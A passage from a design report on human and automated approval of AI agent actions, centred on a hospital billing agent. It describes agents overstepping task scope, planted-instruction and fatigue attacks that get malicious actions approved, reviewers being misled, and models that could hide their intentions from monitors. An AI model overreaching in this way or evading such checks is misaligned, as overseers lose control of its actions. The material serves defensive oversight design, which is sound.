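An allow rule removes approval requests that would always get the same answer, but it may cover more than its author meant, as with the fetch command that also wrote a file. Standing permissions also tend to grow. Only two of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues reviewed offered a way to narrow a permission once someone had widened it.

People may also avoid writing rules that settle an action without asking them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions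 and passed the other ten to the person. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model asks about some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
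| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group with rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group were permitted by an "allow" rule. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

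The groups were small, and Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the comparison isn't fully random. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between that group and the first was statistically reliable, but the difference between it and the second wasn't. The more useful finding for designers may be in the first two rows, where people who got 10 requests were no stricter than people who got 18. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to build up, but the result gives designers reason to doubt that fewer requests will automatically get more thought.

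This is a reason for the hospital to have the data owner write the rules and to choose "allow" or "never" wherever the answer is known in advance. The software shouldn't write rules by watching what clerks approve. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, none of which amounts to consent for next time.

### Narrower access

Reviewers don't have to be asked about actions an agent can't take. Trębacz and colleagues show how much this reduces approval requests in a snapshot of Codex at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox that limited which files and networks the agent could reach, and only the other 720 needed approval. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises developers who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding one working folder, before they loosen any approval rule.

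Sandboxes take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox is also suitable only if everything inside it is safe for the agent to touch. If the hospital put the patient accounts inside the boundary, the agent could read and change all of them without asking for approval. The boundary has to separate the agent from the accounts, and the agent's restricted login can enforce it.

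### One request for many changes

The billing clerk already sees each run's corrections as a single request. Like a preview, this list gives the clerk specific changes to check, but no experiment has measured how grouping corrections affects reviewers' attention. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' survey. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely than others to approve without checking four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to regulated data.

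Grouping also means that one careless click releases eight corrections instead of one. It improves safety only if the clerk gives a group more thought than a single item would have had, which is harder with a long list. In the same survey, 55% of developers found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review. The hospital should therefore keep the groups small and put unusual pairs at the top, such as a patient with two blood samples on the same day, because many clerks will have stopped reading by row 7 of 8.

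### Approving a plan

People push back on plans much more than on single commands, perhaps because a plan arrives while they are still thinking about the task. But one approval can authorise everything that follows. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the first option under a finished plan in Claude Code usually approves it and leaves the remaining decisions to the automated reviewer. Users can instead choose to approve each edit.

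A loosely worded plan would also cover the faulty update to 812 rows. Approval works better if the plan contains limits that software can enforce: only batch 4471, at most eight charges, and at most $240. The clerk then decides once, while paying attention, and the billing system rejects anything outside those limits.

### How automated reviewers decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews tool calls in the user's place. Each call goes through these steps:

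1. The software applies the permission rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule usually sends it to a person, and a narrow allow rule generally lets it through. The software ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python program.
2. Ordinary file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead.
3. Most other calls go to the automated reviewer. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions.
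4. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the call, the model reasons about it at more length before deciding.
5. After a block, the agent gets a reason and can try something safer. After repeated blocks, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic doesn't show the reviewer the agent's explanations or tool results. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and it keeps instructions planted in a document from reaching the reviewer directly. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent.

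Adding the slower check to the quick one reduces wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, while both checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Together, the checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

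Users can lift many blocks by naming the exact action they want, but not the block on data exfiltration, which means sending confidential data or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve exfiltration, so a user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The software also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. An organisation can list its sensitive data locations and who may receive data from each. For example, a hospital could list the billing database and name the insurer as the only outside recipient.

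By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that use its HIPAA configuration, where sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. Staff can still switch to auto mode, so a hospital that wants to prevent its use has to disable it centrally.

Anthropic has also changed how unattended runs work. In March, repeated blocks ended the run. Under the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An overnight billing agent could keep proposing variations of a blocked action until morning unless the hospital's own software stops it after a set number of refusals.

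### Codex and Qwen Code

OpenAI's reviewer in Codex considers only actions that need permission to cross the sandbox boundary. Unlike Anthropic's, it receives tool results and can look things up. Of the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot, it approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Trębacz and colleagues report that stops for human approval fell by a factor of roughly 200 overall. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of the actions caused by planted instructions in three categories of attack.

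Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They also caution that the reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

Alibaba's Qwen Code also has an automated reviewer, with two stages like Anthropic's. All three reviewers normally send a refusal back to the agent first, rather than asking a person whenever they are unsure. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built something closer to the second approach. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over chat. Yan's second group worked in much the same way. The model referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved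 almost half of them.

### How well they do in other tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data.

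The comparison has a selection problem, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and 10 of them did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and those who expect trouble may choose manual approval. Auto mode may be safer, but the result also has other possible explanations.

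Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer against them. Apollo then tested it again with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks alone, the reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Apollo built the attacks to defeat the reviewer, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

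Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. The result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% succeeded when Claude ran without it. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

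The products' worst results were on actions that are harmless in themselves but go beyond what the user wanted. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave all three products the same 128 development and operations tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the automated reviewer approved.

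Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The three reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of allowed actions. Stronger models from the same companies didn't solve the problem. The tasks came from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of Claude Code that also found that most out-of-scope actions got through.

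In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer receives tool results | No | Yes, shortened | No |
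| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Allowed actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Allowed actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

(Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the original runs because the model doesn't always decide the same way twice, and it had only 24 such actions to judge.)

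Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. An office that writes its own limits will forget some, and nobody has tested how well reviewers do when limits are missing.

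The remaining errors matter for the billing agent. Some tasks involved cancelling a computing job by its number, which doesn't show who owns the job. In a separate comparison across several models, reviewers that knew the limits approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. "Reverse charge 88213" has the same problem, because it doesn't show which batch the charge came from. A reviewer that never receives the query results, like Anthropic's, couldn't judge it. Codex had the results but sometimes approved an action it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because it considered the likely damage small.

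### The dispute over approving each action

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that approving each action gives people little control. People stop reading the requests, and the interruptions push them towards settings with no protection, while a model checks the hundredth request as thoroughly as the first. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu on dangers such as planted instructions and data leaks: "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer."

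Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because only they know what they want. A request like "fix this bug" leaves out most of the information needed to settle a doubtful case, and a more capable model can't recover what nobody gave it. They add that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool a second model in the same way. They also say users have become "OK-button machines" under current practice, and propose asking them fewer and better questions.

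The two sides draw their evidence from different kinds of mistake. Anthropic's testers faced commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous without knowing the project's purpose, so the experiment did not test the one advantage that Wang and colleagues claim for people, which is knowing that purpose. The automated reviewers did badly on Yang and colleagues' tasks, which required this kind of private knowledge, but a sentence written beforehand supplied most of what they were missing. This supports the view that intent has to come from a person, but weakens the claim that the person must supply it again at every step.

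Nobody has shown that people would have caught the actions that the automated reviewers missed. Yan's participants knew the task and still approved 40% of the overreach when they saw every action. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 88% of that group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. People can change their minds about their own errands and bank records, but a billing clerk can't do that with a patient's data. If the clerk approves something the hospital's rules don't allow, the approval is an error even if the clerk meant it.

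Advocates of automated review still leave some decisions to people. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Its customers also limit automated approval. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and business software company, told Vorwerck that he checks each call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

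### What the billing clerk should still decide

Under that advice, both of the billing agent's requests should go to a person. The hospital can still have an automated reviewer check them before the clerk does, as long as it can only refuse requests, not approve them. It might stop an obviously bad message before the clerk sees it. The clerk contributes knowledge that the model lacks, such as whether the laboratory received two samples.

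The office should write the task's limits into the agent's permanent configuration instead of typing them into the conversation. Claude Code's reviewer applies limits that a user mentions in conversation, but it rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Limits that must always hold belong in deny rules, which the software applies before the model is involved.

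The rule that sends messages to the clerk for approval should apply to the messaging tool itself. Anthropic warns that a rule matching the opening words of a command misses the same command written another way. If the agent could also send email from the command line, it might contact the insurer without triggering the rule, so the hospital should remove that option.

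## Calculating the cost in time and lost work

A clerk who decides both of the billing agent's requests in every run makes 40 decisions a day. Each request takes time to read and interrupts the clerk's other work, and the run stops until someone answers. The clerk will also refuse some good requests. If the process annoys people enough, they may drop the task or do it with an unapproved tool.

### Decision time

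The simplest calculation multiplies the number of requests by the time each one takes.

| What the clerk approves | Requests a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 1,200 | 16.3 seconds | 5.4 hours |
| Every correction, export and message, one at a time | 200 | 33.2 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Each run's corrections together, then its message | 40 | 60 seconds (assumed) | 40 minutes |

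The first two times are medians from Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, for the barest prompt and for the one that stated the combined consequence. They stand in for billing clerks' average times, which nobody has measured. The true totals are probably higher, because a few hard requests that take several minutes raise the average but barely affect the median. If the average in the second row were 50 seconds, the total would be 2.8 hours.

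In the first row, 4.5 of the 5.4 hours go to approving reads that the clerk has no grounds to refuse.

The 60 seconds in the last row is a guess and may be too low. Half of those requests contain eight corrections, which leaves 7.5 seconds to compare each pair of charges. At 20 seconds a pair, plus 33.2 seconds for each message, the day's total would be 64 minutes. Grouping saves time partly because the clerk reads the instruction and the totals once instead of eight times. The rest of the saving comes from spending less time on each correction, so the clerk may miss more errors.

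### Waiting

The wait for an answer can be far longer than the time needed to decide. Useful figures come from secure research environments, where researchers analyse sensitive records and people check the results before release. Like the clerk reviewing the message to the insurer, these checkers have to decide whether a file of totals identifies anyone.

*Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) reports both waiting and working times for output checks at OpenSAFELY, the platform for research on English general practice records. The service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. They logged their working time on 75 requests, of which about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% less than 30. A request that needed ten minutes of work could easily wait two days, in which case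 checking accounted for well under 1% of the delay.

Other services publish the time that researchers should allow. Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Data Output Review Process* (2022) gives the time for US Medicare and Medicaid records, and NHS England's *Output your results* gives it for the health service's own research environment. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* gives its current target. *Service updates*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), gives a figure published during a period of high demand. The longest time is in the handbook of the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC, 2026), which covers confidential census and tax data.

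| Data | Time to allow for results |
|---|---|
| US Medicare and Medicaid records | 2 business days, longer if complex |
| NHS England records | 3 working days |
| English general practice records | 5 working days |
| UK official statistics | At least 10 working days |
| US census and tax data | At least 6 weeks |

These figures are targets and advice, not measurements, and the amount of work varies between requests. A census request can contain many statistical models, each with its own sample to check, so a 12-row file of totals should take less than six weeks. Queues also affect the wait. The ONS's ten days is twice the turnaround that the Bennett Institute reported for the same service in 2023. According to DARE UK's *SOAR*, two people independently check every ONS output by hand, and a 14-month project has tested whether software could take over part of that work.

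Several services ration their checkers' time. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse allows most research projects three reviews a week, shared by everyone on the project, and some can buy more. NHS England asks for no more than ten outputs a day. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* advises researchers to have all their outputs ready at once so that checkers can review them together. The FSRDC handbook describes a faster process for researchers who need to know only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. The hospital could similarly offer faster review for files with fewer columns, which are quicker to check and disclose less.

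The need to avoid delay can also change who does the review. NHS England's *Secure Data Environment* explains that the health department may check some of its own outputs, for example when a decision can't wait for the standard 48 hours. The department's checkers get the same training as NHS England's, don't report directly to ministers and don't check their own analyses. NHS England audits their work. A hospital with urgent runs could likewise name a second reviewer in advance, which would be safer than letting those runs skip review.

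A few hours' delay does little direct harm in the billing agent's case, because the insurer can wait until the afternoon for its totals. But the longer a request waits, the more likely it is that someone edits one of the accounts, and the correction to that account then needs a new approval. Delay would do much more harm if the agent were arranging a patient's discharge.

### Interruptions

Forty requests spread over an eight-hour day interrupt the clerk every 12 minutes. If we assume the clerk needs one minute to get back to the earlier task each time, the interruptions add another 40 minutes, as much time as the decisions themselves take.

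The clerk can avoid most of this by reviewing requests at set times, but then the runs wait longer. With a session every two hours, a run waits an average of one hour for the clerk to approve its corrections. The agent can export the totals and ask to send the message only after that approval. If the clerk has already left, the second request waits almost two more hours. The clerk should therefore decide all the corrections first and stay for the messages that follow, which cuts the average wait for a whole run from about three hours to just over one.

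### Refused and abandoned work

With the combined-consequence interface, clerks might wrongly refuse about six requests a day. If each one takes ten minutes to sort out, the office loses an hour a day, which is more than the clerk spends deciding.

A refusal can also start the wait again. At NHS England, a researcher must correct a rejected output and submit a new request. Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes how OpenSAFELY's checkers can mark a file "approved subject to change" and explain what to fix, but the corrected file still needs another check. OpenSAFELY's researchers must first check their own outputs and describe what each file shows. The billing agent's software could likewise count the rows and recalculate the totals before sending the clerk a request, so that the clerk rejects fewer.

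Work that people abandon or take elsewhere is the hardest loss to count. Anthropic reports that Gusto, the payroll company, adopted Claude Code's automated reviewer because approval prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. It also reports that, among business customers who adopted the reviewer, its users complete about 25% more code changes. This may partly reflect time saved on prompts, but busier developers may also be more likely to choose the reviewer.

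A hospital billing clerk might paste patient accounts into a personal chatbot because the approved agent is too slow. The hospital would have no contract with the chatbot's supplier, no log and no approval gate. This should count as harm as well as lost time, because a single paste could disclose more data than the gate protects in a month.

Research centres plan for such workarounds. The FSRDC handbook forbids researchers to take handwritten notes out of the secure room or to email unreviewed results from memory. It also requires each project's output to be tracked cumulatively, so splitting a large request into small ones doesn't avoid the stricter review. These rules make shortcuts riskier without speeding up the approved route.

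### When checking saves time

Checks can also save time by catching a mistake before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where to put checks in a long task to minimize its total time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. Most of the participants checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

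The model assumes that each step has a known chance of being right and that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × R(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose(i+1…m) + correct(m) + redo(m…j) + R(m−1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i+1 to j.

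| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| confirm(j) | The time to check the work after step j |
| P(i, j) | The chance that every step from i+1 to j is right |
| R(j) | The expected time from step j to the end, if the remaining checks are in the best places |
| F(m) | The chance that step m is the first wrong one |
| diagnose(i+1…m) | The time to go through the steps until the person finds the error |
| correct(m) | The time to tell the agent what to fix |
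| redo(m…j) | The time the agent takes to repeat the wrong step and those after it |
| R(m−1) | The expected time from the last good step to the end, since the repeated steps may also be wrong |

The formula refers to itself, because R is the smallest T over all possible next checks. A program solves it by starting at the last step and working backwards. Suppose the last step is right 85% of the time and every check, diagnosis and repetition takes one unit of time. The time to explain the correction doesn't affect where the checks should go, so this example omits it. The expected time for the last step is then T = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T), or about 1.5 units.

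Zhou and colleagues illustrate the model with five steps that the agent gets right 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, again with every time set to one. The agent completes all five without a mistake 32% of the time. In their solution, someone who has verified step 1 should next check after steps 2, 3 and 5. The checks are closer together where the agent is less reliable.

The printed formula gives a slightly different answer. These are the totals when it is worked through by hand for four schedules:

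| When the person checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 9.0 units |
| After steps 2, 3 and 5 | 8.0 units |
| After steps 2 and 5 | 7.5 units |
| Only after step 5 | 9.7 units |

The check after step 3 takes more time than it saves, so the published example may use a setting that the paper doesn't mention. The general result still holds, because a few well-placed checks take less time than checking every step or checking only at the end.

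The researchers then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. Each supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

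A billing office would probably save less time. The 13.54% saving appears to come only from trials that contained an error, and extra checks add time to a run without one. The agents' work took 78% of the total time, and most of the saving came from having them repeat fewer steps. A clerk who does something else while the agent works gains little from that, and each added check interrupts the clerk's other work. Only a few participants felt that the checks disrupted the task, but none of the participants had other work to do.

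The model also assumes that the person always recognises an error. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

The model's most serious limit for restricted data is its assumption that the agent can redo any mistaken step. If the agent sends 50 patients' details to the insurer, the model includes the few seconds it takes to send a correct file but not the disclosure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can cause irreversible harm, and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Their model is better suited to scheduling checks within a dry run, where the agent can redo everything except its reads.

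### A rule that counts harm

To decide whether a real action needs review, the hospital has to weigh the time and work lost to the review against the harm it prevents. If a request is dangerous with probability q, and a dangerous request would cause a loss L, the expected loss without review is q·L.

A reviewer who catches a share h of dangerous requests reduces this to q·(1−h)·L. But each review costs c, and the reviewer also refuses a share r of good requests, each worth V. Review therefore pays when

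q·h·L > c + (1−q)·r·V

The left side is the loss the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the value of the good work it stops. The cost c should include waiting and interruptions as well as decision time, but the example below counts only decision time to keep the numbers simple.

The weak reviewer in this example performs like the volunteers whose prompt gave the least information, and the strong reviewer performs like those who saw the combined consequence. The other figures are assumptions. The clerk's time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second. A wrong refusal costs $6, or ten minutes of the clerk's time. One message in 1,000 is dangerous, and sending 50 patients' details to the insurer does $50,000 of harm.

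| For each message | Weak reviewer | Strong reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous requests caught (h) | 45% | 75.8% |
| Share of good requests refused (r) | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| Loss prevented | $22.50 | $37.90 |
| Cost of the decision | $0.16 | $0.33 |
| Cost of wrong refusals | $0.50 | $0.85 |
| Net gain | $21.84 | $36.72 |
| Loss that still gets through | $27.50 | $12.10 |

Review is worth its cost in both cases, and the better interface is worth the extra 17 seconds. At the same one-in-1,000 risk, using the weak reviewer is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $1,500, and using the strong reviewer is worthwhile when it exceeds about $1,600. The strong reviewer is the better choice above about $1,700.

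Nobody knows the true value of q, but it hardly matters for the message. The weak reviewer breaks even when one message in 34,000 is dangerous, and the strong reviewer when one in 32,000 is. At 5,000 messages a year, either reviewer would be worthwhile even if the agent produced only one dangerous message in six years.

The case for reviewing the corrections is less clear. Suppose one correction in 100 is wrong and each wrong one costs $40, including the charge and a phone call to fix it. If the weak reviewer checked each correction separately, the review would prevent $0.18 of loss and cost $0.66. Reviewing eight together for 60 seconds would prevent $1.39 of loss and cost $1.06, a small net saving. This assumes that the clerk still catches 45% of the errors at 7.5 seconds a pair, which is far from certain.

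An average loss of $40 also leaves out rare disasters such as the update that would have reversed 812 charges. If one run in 1,000 produced such an error and each one lost $24,000, catching 45% of them would be worth $10.80 a run, and group review would easily be worth its cost. If the billing system rejected any update above $240, the same calculation would give 11 cents. Software limits can therefore remove much of the need for review, as long as they cover the relevant kind of harm; a dollar limit, for example, doesn't prevent a disclosure.

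The rule can mislead because it compares review only with no review at all. A clerk who caught just 13.6% of dangerous messages, as Anthropic's testers did with shell commands, would prevent $6.80 of loss per message for a few cents' worth of reading time, but would not prevent the other $43.20. The hospital should also compare this reviewer with alternatives, such as a program that blocks any file with patient-level rows.

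Second, the office pays for the review, while patients bear much of the harm. If the hospital counts only its likely fine in L, it will review too little.

### When more requests mean less safety

The rule treats h as fixed, but a tired reviewer probably catches less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when the share caught depends on how many requests the person has already seen. In the notation used above, the simulation sets

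h(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to request C, then two percentage points less with each further request, until only 20% is left.

Applied to the billing office with a capacity of 25 requests a day, the formula gives these averages, assuming that a bad request is equally likely at any point in the day:

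| Requests a day | Average share caught |
|---|---|
| 40 | 94% |
| 200 | 38% |
| 1,200 | 23% |

These numbers come from an assumed curve and don't predict what clerks would do. Turan states that the fatigue is simulated, not measured in people, and that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. The direction is plausible, but the percentages could be far off.

The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions labelled by hand, about two thirds of which were dangerous or needed approval. A model scored each action's risk, and any action above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer. Turan first ignored reviewer fatigue and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a needless request. With that weighting, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything.

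With fatigue included, sending every action for review was no longer the safest choice. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when all were sent. These review rates depend on an unusually difficult set of actions, so the hospital shouldn't copy them. It also shouldn't drop requests at random to save reviewers' attention.

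Attackers can also exploit fatigue. In another simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software requested approval for 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it requested approval for only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with about 250 it succeeded as often as under the stricter policy.

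An attacker could try the same thing on the billing office by planting an instruction that makes the agent propose hundreds of plausible corrections, with a bad one near the end. The software should stop such a run at its limit of eight and report the excess, instead of passing the whole list to the clerk.

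## Measuring whether the gate and the dry run work

To apply the break-even rule, the billing office needs to know what share of dangerous requests a reviewer catches. It doesn't know that share and can't calculate it from its approval rate.

In a year of 250 working days, the office decides 10,000 requests. Suppose 10 of them are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests approved | Good requests approved | Approval rate |
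|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 10 | 9,990 of 9,990 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 9,990 of 9,990 | 100% |
| Refuses ten requests, all of them good | 10 of 10 | 9,980 of 9,990 | 99.9% |

The reviewer in the last row has the same approval rate as the perfect one but catches no dangerous requests. The office therefore has to measure the approval rates for dangerous and good requests separately. It needs both rates because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, a reviewer can avoid unsafe approvals by refusing everything.

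### What to count

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate rate | Tool calls (or runs) that stopped for a person | All tool calls (or runs) | The agent's log |
| Unsafe approval rate | Dangerous requests that the reviewer approved | All dangerous requests | Seeded tests |
| Legitimate approval rate | Good requests that the reviewer approved | All good requests | Seeded tests, and a second person's check of real requests |
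| Mean decision time | Total time between opening a request and answering it | Requests answered | The review screen's log |
| Mean waiting time | Total time between the agent's request and the answer | Requests answered | The approval log |
| Bypass rate | Corrections and messages with no matching approval | All corrections and messages the agent made | The billing system's and mail server's logs, compared with the approval log |
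| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Sum of six ratings, each from 0 to 100 | 6 | A questionnaire |
| Calibration (Brier score) | Sum of squared gaps between confidence and result | Decisions with a known right answer | Seeded tests |
| Preview match rate | Executed actions whose recorded effects equal those in the preview | Executed actions that had a preview | Saved previews and change logs |
| Missed-harm rate | Harmful effects that the preview didn't list | All harmful effects of the executed actions | Planted faults and incident reports |

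For both times, the office should also report the median and the extremes, since one request left over lunch can distort a mean.

The office has to measure the bypass rate from the billing system and the mail server, because a call that bypasses the gate does not appear in the approval log. If users can switch the gate off, the office should also count the sessions in which they do, as Anthropic does for Claude Code.

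NASA-TLX is a workload questionnaire in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The "raw" score is the average of the six ratings. A lower score doesn't always mean a better prompt. In the interface study, volunteers with the barest prompt averaged 27.3 and those with the combined consequence averaged 43.0, but the barest-prompt group approved more than twice as many unsafe requests.

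The Brier score measures whether people know when they might be wrong. After a decision, the reviewer states how likely it is to be right. Over N decisions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. A clerk who is 90% sure adds 0.01 to the sum when right and 0.81 when wrong. Always answering 50% gives 0.25, and lower scores are better. The volunteers scored 0.210 with the barest prompt and 0.143 with the combined consequence.

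Several of these measures need someone to decide which requests are dangerous, and judgements differ. Turan had a model label 125 coding-agent actions in the role of three reviewers. As the pragmatic reviewer, it called 87 actions safe, and as the cautious one, 45. Real people may disagree less or more, but the hospital shouldn't rely on one person's judgement. Two people should separately label every test request against the office's written rules and drop any on which they disagree.

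### Seeded tests

Real dangerous requests are too rare for the office to measure how well the gate and the dry run work, and it may never learn about the ones it approved. A seeded test avoids both problems by mixing harmless copies of dangerous requests into real work.

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners by projecting recorded images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. The software tells screeners that an image was a test right after they answer. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

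The method depends on the copies looking real. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they found a visible flaw or an implausible scene in 34%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for images projected onto bags. A screener who has learned to recognise bad fakes gets a high score that won't carry over to real guns.

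A billing clerk could likewise learn that account numbers starting with 99 are always tests. The best protection is to give each dangerous request a harmless twin, as Wu and colleagues did when they tested Caper on commands. The software builds both requests from the same invented accounts, but the dangerous one's file holds 62 rows and the twin's holds the correct 12. If clerks refuse whatever looks artificial, they will also refuse the twins, and the legitimate approval rate will fall.

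The software should insert the tests at random times, spread over days, clerks and positions in a review session. Attention may be worst at the end of a session, as the drop among Anthropic's testers suggests, so testing only first thing in the morning could make every clerk's results look too good. If the office asks for confidence ratings, it must also ask after some real requests, or clerks will be able to tell which requests are tests.

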